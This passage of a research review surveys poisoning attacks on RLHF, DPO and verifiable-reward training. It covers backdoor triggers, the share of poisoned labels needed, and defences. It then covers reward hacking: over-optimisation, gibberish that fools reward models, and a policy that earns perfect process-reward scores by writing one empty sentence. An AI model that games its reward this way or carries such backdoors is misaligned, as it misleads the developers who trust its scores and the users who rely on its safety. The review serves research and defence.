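In experiments, people who supply training data can corrupt the model. An attacker can fairly easily plant a backdoor in a reward model by falsifying a small share of the preference labels. Getting the backdoor into the finished model is harder, and the results depend heavily on the training method and on what else the attacker controls. Some attacks needed about 200 examples and others needed thousands, while one recent attempt mostly failed even with a tenth of the data poisoned.

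### A backdoor made of false labels

Rando and Tramèr started this line of research with a 2023 experiment. Their attacker is a labeler who adds a secret trigger to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any of them when the trigger is present.

They simulated this on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference dataset, which has about 42,500 pairs. In a random subset they added the trigger and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models from Llama 2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured how often each one scored the safer answer higher:

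| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

According to the paper's introduction, 0.5% poisoning causes a fall from 75% to 44%, averaged across the two sizes. The results section rounds the 44% to "approximately 40%".

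An accuracy of 28% means that, with the trigger present, the reward model preferred the harmful answer 72% of the time, about as often as a clean model prefers the safe one. Without the trigger, its accuracy was almost the same as a clean model's. The larger model was no more resistant, and all seven triggers the researchers tried worked.

They then trained chat models against the 7-billion-parameter poisoned reward models, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. A clean reward model scored the answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker poisoned 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100 labels, ten times as many as it took to mislead the reward model. With a second pass of PPO, 3% was enough, but the backdoor was weaker. An attack limited to prompts about murder also worked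 at 3%, but it generalised poorly to other topics.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF was surprisingly robust and that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker. But reinforcement learning also made the backdoor more general. Models given only supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not respond to the trigger on unfamiliar prompts and topics.

### Why a rare trigger needs so few labels

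If an attacker scattered false labels at random over 0.5% of a dataset, they would do almost nothing. Suppose honest labelers choose the safer answer 75% of the time and the attacker reverses a fraction $f$ of the labels. The share of labels that favours the safer answer is then

$$P = 0.75\,(1-f) + 0.25\,f$$

and the score gap that best fits those labels under the Bradley-Terry model is $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. Without an attack the gap is 1.10. At $f = 0.005$ it is 1.09, at $f = 0.5$ it is zero, and at $f = 1$ it is $-1.10$, a full reversal.

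A rare trigger lets the attacker reach $f = 1$ with few false labels. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, 212 false labels were 0.5% of all pairs but 100% of the pairs with the trigger, because no honest labeler had used it. If the attacker had chosen a word that occurs in a fifth of the prompts, 212 labels would have been only 2.5% of the pairs with that word. The attacker would have needed about 4,250, a tenth of the dataset, just to cancel out the honest labels. The reward model must still learn to treat triggered prompts differently, but a couple of hundred examples were enough for that in the experiment.

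A trigger is hard to notice if it is a common word. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used an ordinary question word. The attacker could only reverse existing labels, and wanted the model to give longer answers, which cost more because providers charge by the token. With 5% of the labels reversed, the poisoned model gave longer answers than a clean one to 70% of the questions that began with the trigger and 54% of the other prompts. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts began with the trigger, so the attacker had to reverse at least a fifth of the labels on those prompts.

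A version of the attack without any trigger increased the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens and the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%. The choice of labels mattered, since reversing a random 5% of the suitable pairs lengthened answers less but made more of them harmful (13.7%). A customer would probably notice the higher bill from longer answers before any safety test detected the cause.

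Reward models for other purposes have the same weakness. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, a 2024 study by Wu, Wang and colleagues, covered robot control and product recommendation as well as language. In the most extreme case, reversing 0.3% of the labels achieved the attacker's goal every time, although the best way to choose the labels differed between domains. The study attacked only the reward model, and the Llama 2 experiments suggest that corrupting a language model trained with it is harder.

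### Why the finished model is harder to corrupt

During reinforcement learning, a poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the policy writes one. Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in a thousand. If training includes 200 triggered prompts, with one answer to each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is only about 18%.

Rando and Tramèr suggest two reasons why larger attacks succeed. More poisoned prompts give the policy more chances to find an answer that the reward model wrongly favors, and they also make the reward model more confident in its mistake. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some false labels because it already has to handle disagreement among honest labelers.

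Later experiments support the idea that the model has to produce the bad behaviour before training can reinforce it. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. Their attacker had more power than a labeler because it could add new pairs, with answers written by another language model. These pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other. In each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one that the poisoned reward model scored highest.

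The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, meaning that the share of answers with the wanted message trended upward and reached at least 10%. For most of the subjects the attacker wanted praised, the model ended up praising them in almost every answer, even when they had nothing to do with the question. Getting the model to criticise a subject was harder. The attack always worked when the model produced the wanted message in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore expect that poisoning the reward model alone would work mainly for very common subjects. They suggest using separate data sources for the reward model and for supervised fine-tuning, so that one attacker is less likely to reach both.

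Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested poisoning fine-tuning and preference training separately and together. They first poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in the fine-tuning data. The model then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. Clean preference training, with either PPO or DPO, then reduced that rate to nearly zero. Poisoning the reward model alone also failed, even when 5% of the preference pairs were poisoned. When the attacker poisoned both stages, the backdoor worked in the finished model.

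This result qualifies the 5% threshold from 2023. Rando and Tramèr also put their poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, "out of simplicity", and state in a footnote that the attack works without this step. That evidently isn't true for every model. Sanderson and colleagues used newer models and first trained them on thousands of refusals, which may have left the policy too few harmful answers to reinforce. Their results also mean that a developer can test each stage separately for poisoning, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor.

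### DPO gives the attacker a shorter path

DPO trains the policy on the stored pairs, so the policy doesn't have to generate the harmful answer itself. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that a backdoor requires poisoning about 0.5% of the data for DPO and at least 4% for PPO. The 0.5% figure assumes that the attacker selects the most influential pairs, and it doesn't hold for every model. On Mistral 7B, poisoning selected pairs did no more damage than poisoning random ones at 0.5%, but far more at 1%. When a random 10% of the pairs were poisoned, DPO and PPO did about equally badly. Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison 2% of the data for a fully reliable backdoor through DPO alone, or at most 1% if they had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples.

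A user's tone can trigger a backdoor, just as a fixed phrase can. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, planted a backdoor that makes the model comply with violent requests when the user sounds angry, so users could trigger it without knowing that it exists. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 72% of such requests in angry wording that it had not seen in training, compared with 48% on the same test for a backdoor triggered by one fixed phrase. With 10% poisoned, the figures were 86% and 51%.

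PPO offered only slightly more protection in these tests. However, the models were not very safe to begin with. The poisoned Llama 3.1 8B also gave harmful answers to 23–28% of normal inputs, so the results may apply less to a carefully trained commercial model.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) report one of the newest results, and the weakest, in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs used in DPO to teach two models to speak negatively of AI whenever the topic came up. On new prompts, Pythia-2.8B did this 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 7%, up from 1% for both.

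Yet both models had learned to prefer the poisoned answers, giving them a higher probability than their rivals in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs. DPO's objective depends only on the probability of one answer relative to the other, so a model can satisfy it while both answers remain unlikely, and then write something else when it answers freely. Wu and colleagues suggest this explanation. Each model had one training run, with a single pass over the data, and started from a clean fine-tuned version, so it's hard to tell which of these differences explains the gap between these results and the stronger ones.

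### Rewards that a program checks

When a program scores the model's answers, there are no preference labels to falsify, but an attacker can still supply prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. They did not alter the scoring program, but exploited the fact that it checked only the model's final answer to each problem.

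After training on the poisoned mathematics set, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 75.7% of triggered requests, compared with 10.7% for a model trained on clean data. For the largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, the rate rose from 11.2% with clean data to 64.3% with poisoned data. Mathematics scores were almost identical with and without the poison, so a developer who checked only those scores would have considered the training successful.

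The studies differ in what they let the attacker do, which explains part of the spread in their results:

| Study | What the attacker controls | Intended effect | Share poisoned | Result in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | Compliance with any harmful request | 5% | Backdoor works; little effect below that share |
| Wang and colleagues, *RLHFPoison* | Labels only | Longer answers | 5% | Longer for 73% of prompts |
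| Baumgärtner and colleagues | New pairs, including the answers | Praise or criticism of a subject | 1% to 4.6% | 18 of 24 attempts succeed |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Labels in DPO data | Compliance with harmful requests | 2% | 100% on triggered requests |
| Dutta and colleagues | Prompts and labels | Compliance with angry, violent requests | 1% | 72% on new wording (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts with checkable answers | Compliance with harmful requests | About 2% | 60% to 76% on triggered requests |
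| Wu and colleagues, *BenchDoor* | New pairs, including the answers | Negative remarks about AI | 10% | 30% and 7% |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. *PoisonBench* (2024) was an attempt to make such results comparable. It varies the model's size, the preference-learning method, the share of poisoned data and the trigger. Larger models were not reliably harder to poison, which is consistent with the Llama 2 results.

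### What a single reversed label does in DPO

For a simple kind of policy, one can calculate the effect of a reversed label exactly. Suppose a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$ describes each prompt and answer, and training adjusts only a list of weights $\theta$. In a log-linear policy, the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$. Take a pair of answers A and B, and write $v = \psi(x,A) - \psi(x,B)$ for the difference between their features. The quantity inside DPO's logistic function is then

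$$z = \beta\,(\theta\cdot v - b)$$

where $b$ is the log of the reference model's odds of A over B. An honest label in favour of A adds $-\ln\sigma(z)$ to the loss, and a reversed label adds $-\ln\sigma(-z)$. Their gradients, which determine how the weights change, are

$$g_{\text{honest}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v, \qquad g_{\text{reversed}} = \beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$$

Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the difference is

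$$g_{\text{reversed}} - g_{\text{honest}} = \beta v$$

As with a reward model, a false label affects the gradient more strongly when the policy is confident and right, but the correct label it replaces would then have had a weaker effect. The two strengths always add up to 1, so reversing the label shifts that example's gradient by the same vector throughout training, whatever the model's current weights.

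Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved this and showed how an attacker could use it. An attacker who knows the dataset and has a target policy can calculate the total shift that would make training end at that policy. The attacker must then find a small set of pairs whose individual shifts add up to that total. This is computationally hard in general, but approximate methods can solve some cases quickly.

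The result also implies a minimum number of labels that an attacker must reverse. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each reversal shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so a total shift of length $G$ requires at least $G/(2\beta)$ reversals. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no set of $K$ reversals can work. These conditions hold when the individual shifts are small and point in many different directions, so a varied dataset offers some protection.

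In one test with 50 real preference pairs, the researchers' methods identified all seven labels they had chosen to reverse. The retrained policy ended up about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. But the researchers had defined the target as the policy those seven reversals would produce, so they knew in advance that the attack was possible. The test doesn't show how often an attacker could reach a target of their own choosing. In a full language model, training also changes the features, so the effect of reversing a label depends on the current weights, which makes an attack much harder to plan.

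Defenders can use the same fact. The length of the shift, $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate it even from labels that an attacker has already corrupted. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai rank the pairs by this length and either remove the top $K$ or give them less weight. They don't try to work out which labels are false. If the attacker reversed at most $K$ of $N$ labels, the false labels that remain after removal shift the average gradient by no more than

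$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest shift among the pairs that the developer kept. The developer also loses whatever the removed honest pairs would have taught the model.

The researchers tested the defence on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels reversed, a deliberately extreme case. When the attacker had reversed the most influential pairs, removing data cut the policy's divergence from the clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against the targeted attack from their earlier paper, it cut the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118, when both versions also had a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With fewer false labels, losing the data sometimes did more harm than the attack. The developer also has to guess $K$ in advance.

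Most earlier work on robust preference learning assumes that labelers err at random, so a method designed to resist deliberate attacks is an advance. But it is poorly suited to rare triggers, because a backdoor may need only a few hundred false labels, and these may not be among the most influential pairs.

### Does the attacker need a share or a number?

A few hundred poisoned pairs might be a large share of a small dataset but a negligible share of a large one. Larger datasets make attacks harder only if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs rather than their number.

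Theoretical work suggests that larger preference datasets are harder to poison. Nika and colleagues analysed an attacker who adds new preference pairs to a dataset instead of changing existing labels. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of that work, the number of added pairs has to grow in proportion to the original dataset. Consistent with this, Rando and Tramèr found that running PPO twice over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than running it once with 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts over the two runs.

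Research on pretraining suggests instead that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, which is a much simpler change than overriding refusals. Guo and colleagues likewise report that 200 prompts were enough whatever the size of the training set, although their sets were all fairly small.

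These findings may conflict less than they seem to. An attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour has to outweigh the honest data, which grows with the dataset. An attacker with a rare trigger has no honest data to outweigh, so the number of poisoned labels needed plausibly stays roughly constant, at least for the reward model. The difference matters in practice because five per cent of a million preference pairs is 50,000 labels, more than any one labeler is likely to supply, whereas 200 labels is a few days' work. Nobody seems to have settled the question for preference data at the scale leading developers use.

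### Attacks that don't need a labeler

Some developers rent or download the software that runs RLHF. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a training platform that secretly alters preference pairs on topics the attacker cares about. The developer's copy of the dataset stays clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the changes.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single ordinary user who can write prompts and vote answers up or down may also change a model for everybody, if the developer trains on those votes. In the experiments, the attacker introduced false facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news. Because the votes apply to answers that the model itself has written, this attack also avoids the problem that blocks many others.

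User votes affect commercial models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. No attacker was involved, but if well-meaning users can shift a model by accident, a coordinated group might be able to do so on purpose, unless the developer limits how much each account contributes.

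A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data faces the most direct risk. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training suppressed the backdoor that the fine-tuning data had planted. But customers usually fine-tune a model after the provider's preference training, so there is no later training that could suppress a backdoor from their data. In those experiments, 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor before preference training, and that many would be easy to hide among thousands of customer chats.

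*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. After fine-tuning on a standard set of everyday instructions, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to about 16% of harmful requests, up from 0.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to about 32%. One plausible reason is that everyday examples all train the model to start with a helpful answer rather than a refusal. A company should therefore repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning, even if it trusts the data.

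### How realistic are these attacks?

A dishonest labeler has less influence than one might infer from the percentages. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had done equal amounts of work, each would have supplied 2.5% of the labels. That is enough for several of the attacks on DPO but only half of what Rando and Tramèr needed for PPO. They also assume that nobody checks the labels, and a developer could make their attack harder by having different people write the prompts and judge the answers. If a language model judges the answers, there are no human labels to falsify, but anyone who supplies the prompts still has some influence.

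The publisher of a dataset is a more serious threat. Publishers control the prompts, answers and labels, and can put any number of poisoned examples in both fine-tuning and preference data. They can also give developers a reason to use the data. Wu and colleagues built poisoned fine-tuning sets that raised models' scores on well-known benchmarks. Scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and method, and the backdoors worked 82% to 100% of the time. The experiments don't show that developers would adopt such data, but developers do choose datasets partly by how much they improve benchmark scores.

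Screening the data can easily find a strange word that appears in hundreds of prompts, and would probably catch the 2023 attack. Natural triggers are harder to detect. Wu and colleagues tried two standard filters, one that looks for odd wording and one that looks for answers the model rates as unlikely. Neither found more than a few per cent of the poisoned examples at an acceptable rate of false alarms, because the poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones. Dutta and colleagues tested six defences on a model with one billion parameters and 10% poisoned pairs. The best defence, which merges the suspect model with others, reduced the attack's success rate on new wording from 76% to 53%.

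Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, often with light safety training. Leading developers train far larger models through more stages, and Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that later clean stages can suppress an earlier backdoor. The results also show that the backdoor can return if a later stage is poisoned too.

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on their own copies of models and data. There appears to be no public record of anyone planting a backdoor in a commercial model through preference data. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary test results unchanged, and outsiders rarely see the data where they might find signs of one.

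## Can the reward model be fooled?

A reward model can be fooled even if all its training labels were honest. Researchers have produced gibberish that leading reward models score far above careful answers. Training can also exploit a reward model's mistakes without an attacker, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highly. Ordinary training probably seldom produces gibberish. It tends to produce long, confident or flattering answers that the reward model overrates, and these mistakes are harder to notice.

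### Training is a search for high scores

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the reward model mistakenly scores a bad answer above the average, training makes that answer more likely too, because the procedure has no way to detect the mistake.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing from a few answers usually gives a better one, but choosing from many makes it more likely that the developer keeps an answer the reward model has scored wrongly. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above every good answer. The developer will keep nonsense about 0.1% of the time when choosing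 from 10 answers, and about 63% of the time when choosing from 10,000.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a smaller proxy reward model on its labels. They then optimised against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score, which represented the true reward, rose at first and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation, and researchers often call the resulting behaviour reward hacking.

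The curves depend on the distance from the reference model, which the researchers defined as the square root of the divergence in the RLHF objective:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and a slightly different one for reinforcement learning, each with its own constants $a$ and $b$:

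$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how fast the true reward improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement. In the best-of-n formula with the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = a/2b = 5$ and falls back to zero at $d = a/b = 10$. At $d = 12$ it is $-2.4$, so the developer would have done better not to optimise at all.

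Best-of-n sampling rarely reaches the peak in true reward. Its divergence is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and $d$ is the square root of that, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives $d \approx 2.4$, where the true reward in this example is still rising. Reaching the peak would require choosing from about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts where the last one ended.

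In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of set-up with a newer training algorithm. When they trained a small model to summarise text, the true reward peaked at a divergence of about 100, or $d = 10$, and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's answers dropped towards 50%, which is chance level.

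In another test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to follow general instructions. Before reinforcement learning, the gold model scored its answers above human-written ones 37.8% of the time. Afterwards the figure was 26.9%, so training had made the model worse. On the summarising task, the same training raised the figure from 27.3% to 66.9%. The damage therefore varies greatly between tasks, and the proxy's score doesn't show it.

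### Deliberate attacks

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the attacker most for answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Such strong disagreement suggests that an answer is bad, even if nobody has read it. Mild disagreement means little. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was only $-0.05$ for ordinary answers, compared with $-0.70$ for the attacker's answers.

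The targets were three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the attacker's answer the higher score in a pair but a judge preferred the other answer. With human judges, the success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly between models or not at all, so a second reward model is a useful check if the attacker has not also targeted it.

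In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues extended the search beyond human language. They put a fixed scrambling step between the attacking model and the reward model, then used reinforcement learning to find scrambled text that scored well. The attacker needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights. One target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The other was its Qwen counterpart, which the open training recipe *Rufus-Air* uses.

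For each of 100 test prompts, the researchers compared eight gibberish answers with a reference answer written by GPT-5:

| Text scored | Llama reward model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 | Qwen reward model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Gibberish, one scrambling method | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
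| Gibberish, another method | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The largest gap in the table is 26.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives odds of about 260 billion to one in favor of a person preferring the gibberish.

The high scores came from particular patterns that the search found. Random tokens, which are also unlike the reward model's training data, averaged about −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answer, so the model doesn't simply give high scores to anything unfamiliar. Scrambling alone doesn't explain the scores either, since the second method's text averaged −18.15 before the attacker had any training. A developer who tests a reward model on random nonsense would therefore miss the problem, just as random noise fails to reveal the weakness of image classifiers.

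The patterns could also depend on length. With the first scrambling method, the opening 1,792 tokens of the gibberish scored about +7 on the Llama model, and adding the last 256 raised the score above +30. Tests that use only short inputs could miss a fault like this.

Plausible but flawed answers are a greater risk to a company than gibberish, which a person can easily reject. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studies such answers with a test called RewardHackBench. It contains 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one that has a specific flaw. For 784 of the pairs, two New York lawyers drafted or revised questions and sound answers on law, policy and compliance. A language model then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results.

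Eight open reward models chose the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Larger models weren't always more accurate, since one with 20 billion parameters scored 79.9% and one with 3 billion scored 82.8%. Two models did much worse than their averages when the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats, choosing the sound answer only 21% and 40% of the time. Training a legal assistant against either of them could teach it to leave out warnings that its users need.

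### Models that judge reasoning, rubrics and other models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary reward model scores only the whole answer. Developers use process reward models mainly for mathematics, hoping to reward sound reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three open process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families.

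The larger Skywork model and the Qwen model gave a solution nearly the same score after it was reworded, as they should. But they were poor at detecting faulty logic. On a scale from 0 to 1, inserting an unjustified assumption lowered scores from the Skywork model by an average of only 0.15, and removing the question lowered scores from the Qwen model by an average of only 0.07.

The researchers then searched for short strings of text that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. With the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same text also raised the scores of eight solutions that the search had not used. With the larger Skywork model, the score for the original solutions never rose above about 0.35, and the search failed entirely against the Qwen model.

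Yet the Qwen model failed when Tiwari and colleagues used it to train a policy. Within 100 steps, the policy earned a perfect score without solving any of the problems. It had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model checks for errors, and a sentence without mathematics has no errors to find. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another.

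Training against the smallest Skywork model failed more subtly. The policy's score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out why, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The policy had few correct solutions to learn from because it had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems came from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. A stronger policy might have made real progress before it found the shortcuts.

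Many developers now use a general language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which trivial additions, such as a short stock phrase or even one punctuation mark, made such judges give high scores regardless of the answer's quality. Changing the order of two answers, or suggesting that other people agree with one of them, could also influence the verdict.

With AI feedback, such mistakes end up in the preference labels. Using a large judge model doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the attack on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people rated the attacker's answer worse in 83% of pairs, but Llama 405B did so consistently in only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial answers may fool judge models too.

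Rubrics usually depend on a judge too. According to Shan and Shao, the wording and layout of a rubric can change the scores. If a model writes a new rubric for each prompt, the reward depends on that model as well as on the judge. If the rubrics also change as the policy learns, the rubrics and the policy can drift together. With a rubric, though, a reviewer can at least see which criterion an answer wrongly passed.

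Even a checkable reward is only as reliable as its checker. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which empty characters or malformed tokens exposed weaknesses in language models used to check answers. A program that compares two numbers doesn't have these particular weaknesses.

### How much does this matter in ordinary training?

Gleave, of FAR.AI, makes the strongest pessimistic argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most proposals for making AI safe use helper systems to train or check a main system. If the main system is trained to increase a helper's score, training rewards it for exploiting the helper's errors, and Gleave expects helpers to have exploitable errors. The post rates the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF and low to medium for imitating human examples, where the main system gains little from fooling a helper. These ratings are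 subjective, but every learned judge in the experiments above had exploitable errors.

Critics reply that RLHF needs few optimisation steps, so the policy explores too little to find the reward model's worst errors. Bukharin and colleagues' results partly support this. The policies they trained performed best after about 50 to 80 steps. When they trained for three times as long, the reward models gave the higher score to the answer that people judged worse in only 18% to 24% of pairs, far fewer than under the deliberate attacks. In their synthetic tests, many answers from over-trained policies were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

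But a reward model can be fooled even in a short training run. The Qwen process reward model was giving perfect scores to worthless answers within 100 steps. Developers also need an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements, to know when to stop, because they can't tell from the proxy's rising score.

Critics also point out that developers can refresh the labels. People compare the policy's latest answers, the developer retrains the reward model on their choices, and training continues. They argue that the reward model then only has to be right about the kinds of answers the policy currently writes, rather than every possible text. This is a good argument because fresh labels address the main cause of the decline, which is that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from those in the reward model's training data.

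None of the experiments here tested repeated human labelling directly. The closest evidence comes from Bukharin and colleagues, who stopped their attack by adding about 1,000 bad answers to the training data in each of two rounds. But each patched version of the Go program KataGo still lost to a newly trained opponent.

Collecting new labels is also too slow to keep up with training. A training run in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours, whereas vendors typically deliver human labels in weekly batches. A developer can pause training until the labels arrive, but this delays the model. New labels also correct only the errors that labelers can see. Labelers will spot gibberish, but they may miss a false statement in a fluent answer on tax law.

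The critics' other defence is the divergence penalty, and a rough calculation shows how much its effect depends on the coefficient $\beta$. Suppose that a 2,000-token piece of gibberish scores 26 points more than a good answer, and that the reference model gives each of its tokens a probability of one in 1,000. A model that always wrote this text would diverge from the reference model by about 14,000. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty would be about 140 points, far more than the gain in score. With $\beta = 0.001$, it would be only 14 points, and training would still favour the gibberish. The probability is invented, and the penalty for repetitive gibberish might be smaller because language models readily continue repetition. Zhang and colleagues used no penalty in their search, so their results don't show that ordinary RLHF would find such text.

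The same penalty hardly discourages changes of style. If the reference model leaves out a caveat in one answer out of five, always leaving it out means a divergence of $\ln 5$, about 1.6. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is only 0.016 points, so it would be outweighed even if the reward model mistakenly scored answers without the caveat very slightly higher.

In Ono and colleagues' experiments, too, the penalty helped but was not enough. The true reward collapsed with $\beta = 0.001$, and it still peaked and then declined with $\beta = 0.01$. A stronger penalty would also limit how much the policy could improve.

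The critics are therefore probably right that well-run RLHF won't produce gibberish, and Gleave is right that the policy will exploit the reward model to some extent. Errors close to normal answers are the most likely to survive, because the penalty there is small and labelers are easily misled.

### Which repairs work?

One repair is to find answers that fool the reward model and add them to its training data as rejected answers. When Bukharin and colleagues did this, policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with standard RLHF. The best result improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a wider margin of safety. The procedure took three times as much computing as standard RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

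Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models against several kinds of manipulation at once. They then edited rejected answers, in up to 512 steps, to try to make them outscore the preferred ones. Simple edits to letters and words succeeded 93% of the time against an ordinary reward model and 63% of the time against one trained to resist manipulation. The success rate of word swaps chosen using the model's weights fell from 95% to 65%. Natural-looking word swaps still worked 97% of the time, down from 99%, but the average number of edits needed rose from 49 to 83.

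The hardened reward models also produced somewhat better policies. Another language model compared the answers and preferred those from the resulting policy in about 46% of cases and those from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. Because the judge was also a language model, it may share some of the biases that the hardening was meant to remove.

HARVE edits the reward model without retraining it. Many reward models turn a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers $h$ and calculate the score as a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$. Liu and colleagues collect pairs in which the flawed answer wrongly wins and average the difference between the two lists of numbers. This gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1, that the reward model mistakes for quality. They then reduce the weights along that direction:

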